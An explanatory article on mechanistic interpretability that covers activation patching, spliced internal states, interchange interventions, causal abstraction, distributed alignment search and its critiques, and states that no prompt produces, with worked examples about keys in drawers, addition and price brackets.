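# Spliced activations and internal states that no prompt produces

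## What a language model stores as it reads, and how activations are copied between runs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate values, which are its only record of a passage when it answers questions about it. Researchers with access to the network can save these values, alter them, and then resume the computation. They can also copy values from the model's run on one text into its run on another. The result, called a *spliced state*, is an internal state that neither text would have produced and that, in some cases, no text would produce.

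Researchers build spliced states mostly to find out how a model stores a situation. Suppose a story puts a key in a drawer and a coin in a jar. The model might store the two facts separately, so that an experimenter could swap one without the other, or it might store them mixed together in a single record. Its ordinary answers can't show which it does, because either kind of storage can produce correct answers. Splicing is one of the methods of *mechanistic interpretability*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

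### From text to activations

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The network gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*.

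A layer does not discard the vector it receives; it adds to it. For a single token position,

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the activation after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention, and m(l) is the contribution of a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the token's *residual stream*.

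Attention moves information between positions, and no other part of the transformer does. At each layer the network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update token t, it compares the query of t with the key of each token i up to and including t:

score(t, i) = q(t) · k(i) / √d

with d the length of the key vectors. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the weighted average of the values, after one more learned matrix, goes into the residual stream of t. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, set out the formula in full. A layer runs several such operations side by side, its *attention heads*.

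None of this depends on tokens after t. In "The key is in the drawer", the activation at "drawer" can therefore contain a lot about the key, but the activation at "key" cannot contain anything about the drawer. Information also never travels back down the layers. It moves only up through the layers at one position and across positions within a layer, the two routes that *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, an attention head therefore cannot use what an earlier position computes only at a higher layer, and sometimes has to compute the same thing again.

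Since later tokens never alter earlier ones, the keys and values of a passage stay the same however the text continues. Software for running these models therefore computes them once, stores them in a *key-value cache*, and processes only the new token at each further step. When a question follows a passage, the question's tokens get all their information about the passage through the cached keys and values. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) build their method on this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Because the activations over a passage hold all the information about it that the model uses, changing them changes the information available for every later question.

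### Tools for reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property of the text from an activation. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, fed the model Llama-3.2 long lists of random numbers, each scattered around one of nine possible averages, and trained probes to identify the average. The probes were right 87 percent of the time at the lowest layer and 99 percent at the highest.

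A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, each ideally standing for one concept. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to activations during a run to shift the output. They often compute it by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another.

If a probe can read a fact from an activation, the fact is *decodable* there, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) met this problem in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They had trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which depends partly on whether a word in one sentence is more general than its counterpart in the other ("dogs" and "pugs", say). They trained probes for this relation at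 36 places in the network, and the probes read it well at 34 of them. This result doesn't show which of the 34 copies, if any, the network uses to produce its answer. To find out, one has to change an activation and see whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching, step by step

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, and the experimenter observes the output. Take two short texts:

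- Base text: "The key is in the drawer. Nobody has moved it."
- Source text: "The key is in the kettle. Nobody has moved it."

Assume that "drawer" and "kettle" are one token each, so that the positions line up. The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the source text and save the activations at "kettle". This is the *source run*.
2. Run the model on the base text, ask where the key is, and note the probabilities of "drawer" and "kettle". This is the *base run*.
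3. Run the base text again, but at the position of "drawer" overwrite the activations with the saved ones.
4. Ask the same question and compare the two probabilities with those from step 2.
5. Repeat with other positions and layers, to map where a replacement matters and where it does not.

If the answer changes to "kettle", the inserted activations carried the difference between the two texts in a form that the rest of the network uses. The base run is also called the "target" or "destination" run, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention as other names for the technique. *Interchange intervention* is best kept for a patch that tests a stated hypothesis about which variable the activation encodes. The theory of causal abstraction defines this use precisely.

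What a patch can detect depends on the choice of texts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version locates the parts that register the language. In the example of the key and the kettle, only the container changes, so the experiment can't detect any component that registers only that the sentence is in English or concerns a key.

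The effect of a patch also depends on how many layers it covers. Patching a position at every layer amounts to replacing its entries in the key-value cache. If the experimenter patches only layer 20, the keys and values that the lower layers computed from "drawer" remain, and later tokens can still attend to them.

Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a browser tool that lets people without programming skills run such experiments. In one of their examples, reading an activation and patching it give different results. They took the layer-20 activation at "Tower" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and read it with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own final output step to an intermediate activation. This ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. But when they copied the same activation into the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's prediction changed from "Rome"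 to "Paris".

### Freezing later activations or recomputing them

In the base text, a second sentence, "Nobody has moved it", follows the one that mentions the drawer. When the model processed this second sentence, attention gave its tokens access to "drawer", so their activations may well contain some trace of the drawer, perhaps most of all at "it". After the patch, the experimenter has to decide what to do with those activations.

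One option is to *recompute*, which means the model processes the second sentence afresh on top of the inserted activations. In this example, with a patch at every layer, that would only reproduce the source run, because the words before and after "drawer" are the same in both texts and the patched position now matches the source run. Recomputing produces a new state only if the texts also differ before the patch, or if the patch covers only some of the layers or components.

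The other option is to *freeze* the later activations. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) defines freezing as a special case of patching in which an activation keeps the value it had on the same text without the earlier edits. The state is then truly spliced, because one position holds "kettle" and the activations for the sentence after it come from a run whose text mentioned a drawer. Feng and Steinhardt chose this option because they wanted to know how the finished record of a passage stores its facts, not how the model builds that record.

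Freezing the later activations and recomputing them support different conclusions. If the later activations are frozen and the answer still changes to "kettle", the patched position stores the location, and the question's tokens read it from there despite any remaining traces of the drawer. If the answer does not change, the patched position may still store the location but be outweighed by a second copy at a later position. If the later activations are recomputed, a changed answer shows only that the information originated at the patched position, because the question's tokens may be reading it from later positions that were updated after the patch.

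Experimenters can also freeze only part of the computation that follows a patch. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first let all later computation respond to the patch. In a follow-up, they held the MLP contributions at the patched token fixed. Patches at the lowest layers then lost their effect, while patches at higher layers kept most of theirs, so the low-layer activations had acted through the MLPs above them. *Path patching* extends this by letting a patch reach only one chosen component.

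A patch that changes nothing is weak evidence that the activation is unimportant, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. If the output needs both A and B, inserting the right value of A into a run that lacks both changes nothing, even though A is essential. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A in a working run also changes nothing, because B still produces the output. They therefore distinguish two experiments. Patching from a working run into a broken one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Real networks do contain such backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three attention heads that did most to copy a name into the output of GPT-2 small, other heads compensated so well that the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent.

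In 2020 Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied to language models a statistical technique that separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4 and 31.5 percent. They then left "nurse" in the text, set chosen neurons to the values they had under "man", and measured how much of the shift in probabilities this reproduced. The same year Geiger and colleagues exchanged vectors between BERT's runs on different sentence pairs, coined the term "interchange intervention", and compared the results with the predictions of a short algorithm. Meng and colleagues made the approach widely known in 2022. They corrupted the subject of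 a factual sentence with random noise, which lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and then restored single activations from the clean run. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points.

### Two senses of "belief"

To describe the effect of a patch, Feng and Steinhardt say that a model *believes* a context if it answers questions as that context would require, and that it is *confused* if no context fits its answers. They say this is shorthand and implies nothing about human-like beliefs. If the patched model answers "kettle" when asked where the key is, it believes, in this sense, that the key is in the kettle. How strict the definition is depends on which questions are asked. A model might answer "kettle" to that question but then say that someone who wants the key should open the drawer.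 It would pass a test that included only the first question, but fail if the second were added.

Another line of research uses the same word for a probability distribution over hidden causes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on strings of symbols from a source that moves at random between three hidden states. An ideal predictor would update its probability for each state after every symbol. A linear regression recovered those probabilities from the transformer's residual stream, including the fractal pattern that theory predicts for them.

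Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight sparse-autoencoder directions, with the active direction wandering step by step around a ring. A second, smaller transformer was trained only on these documents. A probe at this transformer's best layer explained 49 percent of the variance in an ideal observer's probabilities. The probe's top guess was the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer. Most of this probably comes from recognizing the eight directions. A control model, trained on documents that jumped between the directions in no particular order, reached 41 percent on the first measure, which leaves a modest 8 points for knowledge of the ring to explain.

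The two senses of "belief" can give different descriptions of the same model. In the first sense, a belief is a graded distribution that researchers look for inside the network. Shai and colleagues stress that several different distributions can lead to exactly the same next-token prediction. Belief in Feng and Steinhardt's sense depends only on the model's answers. A model whose activations encode "drawer, 60 percent; kettle, 40 percent" might answer "drawer" every time, and would then believe, in their sense, that the key is in the drawer. The splicing experiments use the word in this operational sense.

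### Modular and compositional representations

An older dispute lies behind these experiments. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can understand "the puppy loves Sandy" can also understand "Sandy loves the puppy". They explained this by saying that the mind recombines the same parts, and they doubted that neural networks could explain it without merely implementing a symbolic system. Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have parts too. A network can combine a vector for each item with a vector for its role (lover, loved) and add up the results. The sum has a definite structure even though no single unit holds any one part.

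Patching turns part of that dispute into an experiment. Take two texts with two facts each:

- Base text: "The key is in the drawer. The coin is in the jar."
- Source text: "The key is in the jar. The coin is in the shoe."

The experimenter copies the activations at "jar", in the first sentence of the source text, over those at "drawer", and freezes everything after them.

We can't predict the outcome of the exchange from the fact that a probe can read "drawer" from the original activations. The network might not use that copy, in which case its output would still place the key in the drawer. Or the activations might also carry information about the rest of the scene, in which case the exchange could disrupt the network's output about the coin as well.

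A representation is *modular* if the part that stores one fact can be exchanged without disturbing the other facts. If the representation here is modular, the model should now place the key in the jar and leave the coin where it was. Feng and Steinhardt call their version of this property factorizability. It requires the network to mark which container belongs to which object, a task known as *binding*, and the mark to remain intact after the exchange.

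In a *compositional* representation, the parts and the way they are combined determine the content of the whole, so new combinations work. In the spliced state, the key and the coin are both in the jar, a combination that appears in neither text. If the representation is compositional, the model should answer yes when asked whether the two are in the same place, as it would after reading a text that put both in the jar.

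A network could have one property without the other. Suppose it stores the two locations separately, but also records at the end of the passage that the objects are apart, and uses that record to answer the joint question. After the splice, it would answer that the key is in the jar, that the coin is in the jar, and that they are in different places. The two locations would be stored modularly but would not form a compositional whole, and Feng and Steinhardt would call the model confused. If the experimenter had let the model recompute the later tokens, the record might have changed too, hiding the fault. A code that gives each container a prime number and stores a pair as the product would be compositional but not modular. The product 15 stands for 3 and 5, and 21 for 3 and 7. Every new pair gets a code by the same rule, and anyone who knows the rule can recover both members. But no digit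 of 21 holds the 7, so the 7 can't be cut out and replaced.

A failed splice therefore does not show that the representation lacks parts, because the experimenter may have cut in the wrong place. Confused output is also weak evidence against modularity if the splice pushed the network's activations outside the range that ordinary text produces.

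## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The prediction about the key and the coin came from an informal idea of how a model might store two locations. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter makes such a prediction exact by writing the idea down as a short algorithm. The experimenter then performs the same exchange in the algorithm and in the network, and checks whether their outputs agree.

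### The same exchange in an algorithm and a network

An algorithm, in this setting, is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from earlier variables. A neural network fits the same description, with activations as its variables, so one definition covers both. Take a system M, a base input b, a source input s and an internal variable V:

exchange(M, b, s, V) = the output of M on b, with V held at the value it takes when M runs on s

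Everything that depends on V responds to the new value. Everything else stays as the base input made it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with addition. Suppose that a network receives three numbers and outputs their sum, and that a researcher suspects it adds the first two before it adds the third:

S = x + y
output = S + z

On the base input (1, 2, 3) the algorithm outputs 6, and on the source input (4, 5, 6) it outputs 15. In the source run S is 9. If the researcher sets S to 9 in the base run, z is still 3, so the algorithm outputs 12.

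The hypothesis is that some location L in the network stores S. To test this, the researcher patches L from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3).

### Three grades of evidence

If the output moves from 6 to 8, the rest of the network uses whatever is at L. But random noise at L would probably have changed the output too, so the result is very little evidence of what L stores.

Suppose the output becomes 15, the source's own answer. This is better, because it shows that L carries enough information to determine the answer. But L may just hold the finished total. Every network has such places, since the last activation before the output always determines the output. In the key and kettle example, "kettle" was also the source's own answer. A patch that produces it shows that the activation carried the container's identity, but doesn't show how the network combines that identity with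 anything else.

The output 12 is much stronger evidence. Neither original run produces it, so the patch can't have just carried an answer across. The network must have combined something from the source with something from the base. It would be similarly strong evidence if a model put the key and the coin in the same place after the splice, because both original texts put them in different places.

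Even so, 12 does not single out x + y. Each number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so a location that held x + z or y + z would also give 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, every hypothesis predicts a different number:

| What L stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
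| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

A third answer therefore supports an explanation only to the extent that it rules out rival explanations, so researchers run many pairs of inputs. But if they always exchange the whole of L, no number of pairs can show whether L stores the single number 9 or stores 4 and 5 separately and leaves the addition to a later layer. Both cases would produce the same results.

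When a task has only two possible outputs, the nearest equivalent of a third answer is a "yes" that the algorithm gives after an exchange between two inputs that each give "no".

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs an *alignment map*. It assigns a separate part of the network's activations to each variable of the algorithm, and it says which activation values stand for which values of the variable. Some activations may correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, under that map, if the following holds for every input and every intervention that the map can translate:

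translate(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. If x, y and z are single digits, the addition network has 1,000 possible inputs, so checking S alone takes a million ordered pairs of base and source.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use a network's ordinary runs to build the map. A map built this way covers only activation values that some input produces. It can't translate a vector that an experimenter invents, so the algorithm can't be used to make predictions about that vector. Every part inserted in an interchange intervention comes from a real run, so the map covers each part, even if no input would produce the resulting state as a whole.

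The definition allows L to contain information about z, so a probe might well read z there. The algorithm only requires that the source's z does not affect the output after an exchange at L.

Correct answers on every input are not enough for causal abstraction, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small network that shows why. It computes "p and q" for inputs that are 1 (true) or 0 (false):

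h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
h2 = 0.05p + 0.50q
output = true if h1 + h2 is greater than 1

The network is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h1 stores p and h2 stores q. With the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 0, the intervention replaces the base's p with the source's. The algorithm then has p = 1 and q = 1 and outputs "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 while h2 stays at 0.50, a pair of values that no input produces. Their sum is 0.95, and the network outputs "false".

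*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, measures how close a network comes to the ideal. It is the share of exchanges after which network and algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (number of exchanges with matching outputs) / (number of exchanges)

Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which base and source are the same input. The small network has 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to exchange, which gives 32 exchanges. Of these, 26 match, so the IIA is 81.25 percent.

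A network that always output "false" would score 75 percent on this test, because the algorithm outputs "false" after 24 of the 32 exchanges. The algorithm predicts a changed answer in only eight exchanges, and the network matches it in four of those. Chance agreement of this kind affects every task with few possible outputs. If two outputs are equally common, guessing scores 50 percent, and if one is more common, always giving that one scores higher. An IIA therefore means little unless it is reported with a baseline or a separate count of the exchanges that should change the answer.

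### Several sources at once

An experimenter can also take different variables from different sources, as long as the parts of the network that hold them do not overlap. In the addition example, suppose a second location holds a copy of z. If the base is (1, 2, 3), S comes from (4, 5, 6) and z comes from (2, 2, 7), the algorithm outputs 9 + 7 = 16. The three inputs on their own give 6, 15 and 11.

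Here the base contributes nothing to the predicted answer. If changing the base changes the network's output, some information must be reaching the output by a route that the algorithm leaves out. Exchanging one variable at a time can miss such a route, as well as interference between two variables that each pass the test alone. In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues also allow the inserted value to come from a run that already contains an exchange. Path patching, which lets a patch act only along chosen connections between components, is one example.

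### Testing BERT against natural logic

In the same 2021 paper as the addition example, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a task on which earlier general-purpose networks had failed. The network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program had generated all the labels using a system of rules called natural logic. The program compares matching words, combines the results into relations between phrases (such as "baker" and "angry baker"), and continues up to the whole sentences. Since the labels came from a known algorithm, the obvious hypothesis was that a successful network had learned something similar.

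After training, BERT labelled 88.5 percent of the test examples correctly. A *BiLSTM*, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, reached 46.3 percent. The algorithm has 14 intermediate steps, each computing a relation, and the researchers tested whether BERT computes each relation somewhere and uses it for the label. They took 1,000 examples that BERT labelled correctly and exchanged activations between all one million ordered pairs, at each location they considered. Because there are three labels, an exchange can produce a label that neither example has. In one illustration, the base is an entailment and the source a contradiction, and exchanging the relation between the noun phrases should give "neutral".

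The researchers did not expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every exchange, in both directions, matched the algorithm. The set also had to contain at least one exchange that should change the label. For almost every step, BERT had such a set covering a substantial part of the 1,000 examples, while the BiLSTM's sets were much smaller. The best location for the relation between the object noun phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective of the first sentence's object. Probes could read this relation at nearly every location the researchers tried, but exchanges worked at only a few.

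This is good evidence that some of BERT's activations play the role that the algorithm assigns to them, but it has two weaknesses. First, a set needs only one exchange that should change the label, so it can qualify even if the algorithm predicts no change for nearly all its other exchanges. Second, the training data included separately labelled pairs of phrases for every step of the algorithm, and without them BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5 percent. The researchers had therefore partly taught BERT the relations they later looked for, although the BiLSTM had the same training data and learned much less from it.

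In the 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues returned to this task and gave BERT additional training examples, made by moving phrases from one sentence pair to another. BERT's answers became perfect, but its IIA for the step they tested remained very low. They then trained BERT on the exchanges themselves, with the algorithm's output as the correct answer, and both scores came close to 100 percent when they assigned the relation to the sixth layer or above. So two networks can be equally good at the task while only one follows the algorithm at the chosen location. The other might still follow it elsewhere, because the researchers had chosen the location in advance.

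### Distributed alignment search

So far the exchanges have moved whole activations or fixed groups of units. A network may instead spread a variable over many units, each of which also takes part in storing others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with another network for "p and q":

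h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = true if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8

This network is also right on all four inputs. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Exchanging p should give "true". But the source's h1 is 0.60 and the base's h2 is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so copying h1 gives "false". The exchange fails because the network has rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the axes back, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q, and every exchange works.

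*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) searches for such a rotation automatically. Let h_b and h_s be the activations at the same place in the base and source runs.

1. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the axes but preserves lengths and angles.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of R and continue the base run with it.

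As a formula:

h′ = R⁻¹ [ (I − P) R h_b + P R h_s ]

I is the identity matrix, and P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. For an orthogonal matrix the inverse equals the transpose, so the formula also reads

h′ = h_b + RᵀPR (h_s − h_b)

The method subtracts the base activation from the source activation, projects the difference onto a k-dimensional subspace, and adds the result to the base activation. With several sources, each gets its own block of coordinates.

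DAS learns R by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. For each exchange, the algorithm supplies a *counterfactual label*, which is its own output after the same exchange (12 in the addition example). Training adjusts R so that the network's outputs after the exchanges match these labels as closely as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. Because any subspace that yields the right outputs meets the training objective, DAS can also find a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

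Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100 percent, while the best alignment found by searching through groups of neurons reached 60 percent. By the third layer, the IIA for DAS had fallen to near 50 percent, which is chance. They measured these scores on the same data they used to train R, so they show how well a rotation can fit that data, not how well it generalizes to new cases.

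A second rotation within the subspace DAS has found can show whether a network stores 9 or stores 4 and 5. In the equality network, the researchers searched the subspace for "the first two are equal" for a smaller one that holds the identity of the first object. Their best result was 51 percent, so the network does seem to store the relation itself. In BERT, on a task about whether one word is more general than another, DAS found a subspace for that relation with an IIA of 100 percent, but it split almost perfectly, at 97 to 98 percent, into one part for each word. The subspace therefore stored the two words rather than their relation, which later layers could work out.

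### How Alpaca checks a price

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model trained to follow instructions. The researchers prompted Alpaca to answer yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise. For the prices 1.30 and 8.55, the right answer is yes for 3.50 and no for 9.50. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. The researchers used a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to exchange, and applied it at seven layers and at positions from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt.

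They compared four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | What it stores on the way | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | that, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
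| Bracket identity | the two prices as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because an IIA of 0.72 would look like partial success if chance were 0.50, but it is only about 0.12 above the random rotation. The two boundary algorithms are 0.36 to 0.40 above theirs. These two are compatible, since the first is a coarser description of the second. The results suggest that Alpaca compares the amount with each price and then combines the two comparisons. It appears to finish the comparisons by layer 10 of 32, shortly after processing the amount, and later copy the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

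The two-boundary algorithm also allows the stricter test for tasks with two outputs. With prices of 1.30 and 8.55, the correct answer is "no" for both 9.50 and 1.00. If the experimenter copies only the value of "below the upper price" from the run on 1.00 into the run on 9.50, both conditions hold, and the algorithm outputs "yes".

The rotation matrix R for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, so Wu and colleagues had to rule out that the training had merely found a way to control the output. They trained R on the single bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 and then tested it on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text in front of the prompt and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". They also ran the search on a LLaMA with random weights, which could not do the task. The alignment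 found there reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about what a constant answer would score (0.66), but it fell to zero in every transfer test and on a second random network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for its variables. Other researchers have since used it to test an algorithm for tracking what characters in a story believe. The strategy can only support algorithms that somebody has thought of, and more than one may fit. Wu and colleagues point out that failure is also hard to interpret, because DAS would miss a variable that the network stores in a strongly non-linear way.

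### The objection from flexible maps

That last limitation invites an obvious improvement. If a rotation can miss a variable, why not use a more flexible map? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what goes wrong. The definition of causal abstraction requires that a researcher can invert the alignment map, but it does not require the map to be linear. Their theorem uses five assumptions:

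1. The possible inputs are countable. Finite texts are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations. An activation then identifies its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
3. At every layer, there is some activation from which the network goes on to produce any given output.
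4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

If all five conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map under which the network's output matches the algorithm's after every exchange between inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100 percent, whatever the network actually does.

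The addition example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that a network adds y and z first and never computes x + y. By the second assumption, its activation in some layer still identifies all three numbers, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover them and make x + y one of its coordinates. The researcher exchanges that coordinate, which is now 9, and leaves the others at their values for the base input (1, 2, 3). The map must then convert this combination back into an activation. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 12, and the map can return that one. The exchange succeeds, but the map has performed the computation that the network was hypothesized to perform.

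Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because proving that a map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it. They repeated the equality task with two kinds of map, rotations and an invertible neural network. With rotations, scores fell steeply by the third layer, as before. With the invertible network, which is a more flexible map, scores were close to perfect in every layer, so the earlier conclusion about where the network keeps the two equalities depended on the choice of map. The flexible map still reached more than 80 percent on a network with random weights.

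They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm stores which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. Only the two larger models learn this task, yet the flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem does not apply. In one case, the result was weaker than the theorem implies. An algorithm for the equality task that only copies the first object stayed at about 50 percent even with the flexible map, which the researchers think was probably because the map was still too small.

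### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. The Pythia experiments offer some support. The largest model starts to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, whereas the linear map's score rose roughly with the model's performance, as a measurement of the model should. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task. And other researchers have found concepts that networks encode non-linearly, which a linear map would miss or distort.

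A second reply is to test the map on cases unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the flexible map's IIA dropped to a low level. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than where the model stores their order. An ordinary test set is too weak, because their maps did well on new examples of the familiar kind even for networks with random weights. The new cases have to differ in some way that matters to the hypothesis. The test is also useful only if genuine alignments can pass it. The Alpaca alignment passed several such tests, and the alignment with a random LLaMA failed all of them. This makes the reply the most convincing of the group, though the researcher still has to decide which differences count.

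The remaining reply is to choose the map from independent knowledge of how the network encodes the variable. If there is already good reason to think the encoding is linear, that evidence justifies a linear map. Sutter and colleagues also recommend choosing the map this way, case by case. Without such knowledge, a researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who work with probes faced the same choice, since a sufficiently powerful probe can compute a property that the network never uses, and they did not agree on a solution.

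The objection is weakest when the experiment uses no trained map. An experimenter who copies the whole activation at "jar" over the one at "drawer" chooses only the positions and the layers, so the copy cannot add hidden computation between the two runs. But this method is less flexible. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, maps that used the network's units unchanged generally scored worst, even on networks that had learned the task. A third answer from a plain copy is therefore strong evidence for the hypothesis, while a failure may mean only that the network stores the variable in a form that whole activations do not separate.

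## Which states no prompt produces: impossible boards and overfull mazes

A spliced state need not match any ordinary run of the model. A state is *reachable* if some prompt produces it without intervention. If S is the set of all prompts that fit into the model's context window, and r(s) stands for the model's activations on prompt s, then

x is reachable if r(s) = x for some s in S

Synthesized states nearly always fail this test, but they fail it for different reasons, and the reason matters more than the failure:

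1. A prompt could express the content and the model could read it, but the activations would come out differently. After the exchange between the two texts about the key and the coin, both objects are in the jar. Anyone can write a text in which they are.
2. A prompt could express the content, but the model can't process that prompt. It may be longer than anything in the training data, for example.
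3. No legal input expresses the content. If a model's only inputs are records of a board game, it has no input for a position that can't arise in play.

Language can express almost anything, because a grammatical sentence can describe an impossible situation. Researchers looking for content that no input expresses have therefore studied small transformers trained on games and puzzles.

### How few states prompts produce

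Othello-GPT is a small transformer whose prompts are lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens and a game lasts at most 60 moves, so there are about 5 × 10^106 possible prompts, including those with illegal moves. Each activation is a list of 512 numbers. At 32 bits per number, there are more than 10^4900 possible activations, so prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

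For large models, this way of counting is too simple. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors. But a state includes the vectors at all positions, and these depend on one another. At any given layer, the first vector depends only on the first token, so it can take at most 128,000 of the 2^65,536 conceivable values. Each later vector has the same limit once the tokens before it are fixed.

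Different prompts also give different activations. Sutter and colleagues had proved this for transformers with random weights, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended it to trained ones. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' last activations as a function of the network's weights. Because a transformer consists of very smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two activations differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same last activation, and training by gradient descent doesn't lead to such weights either.

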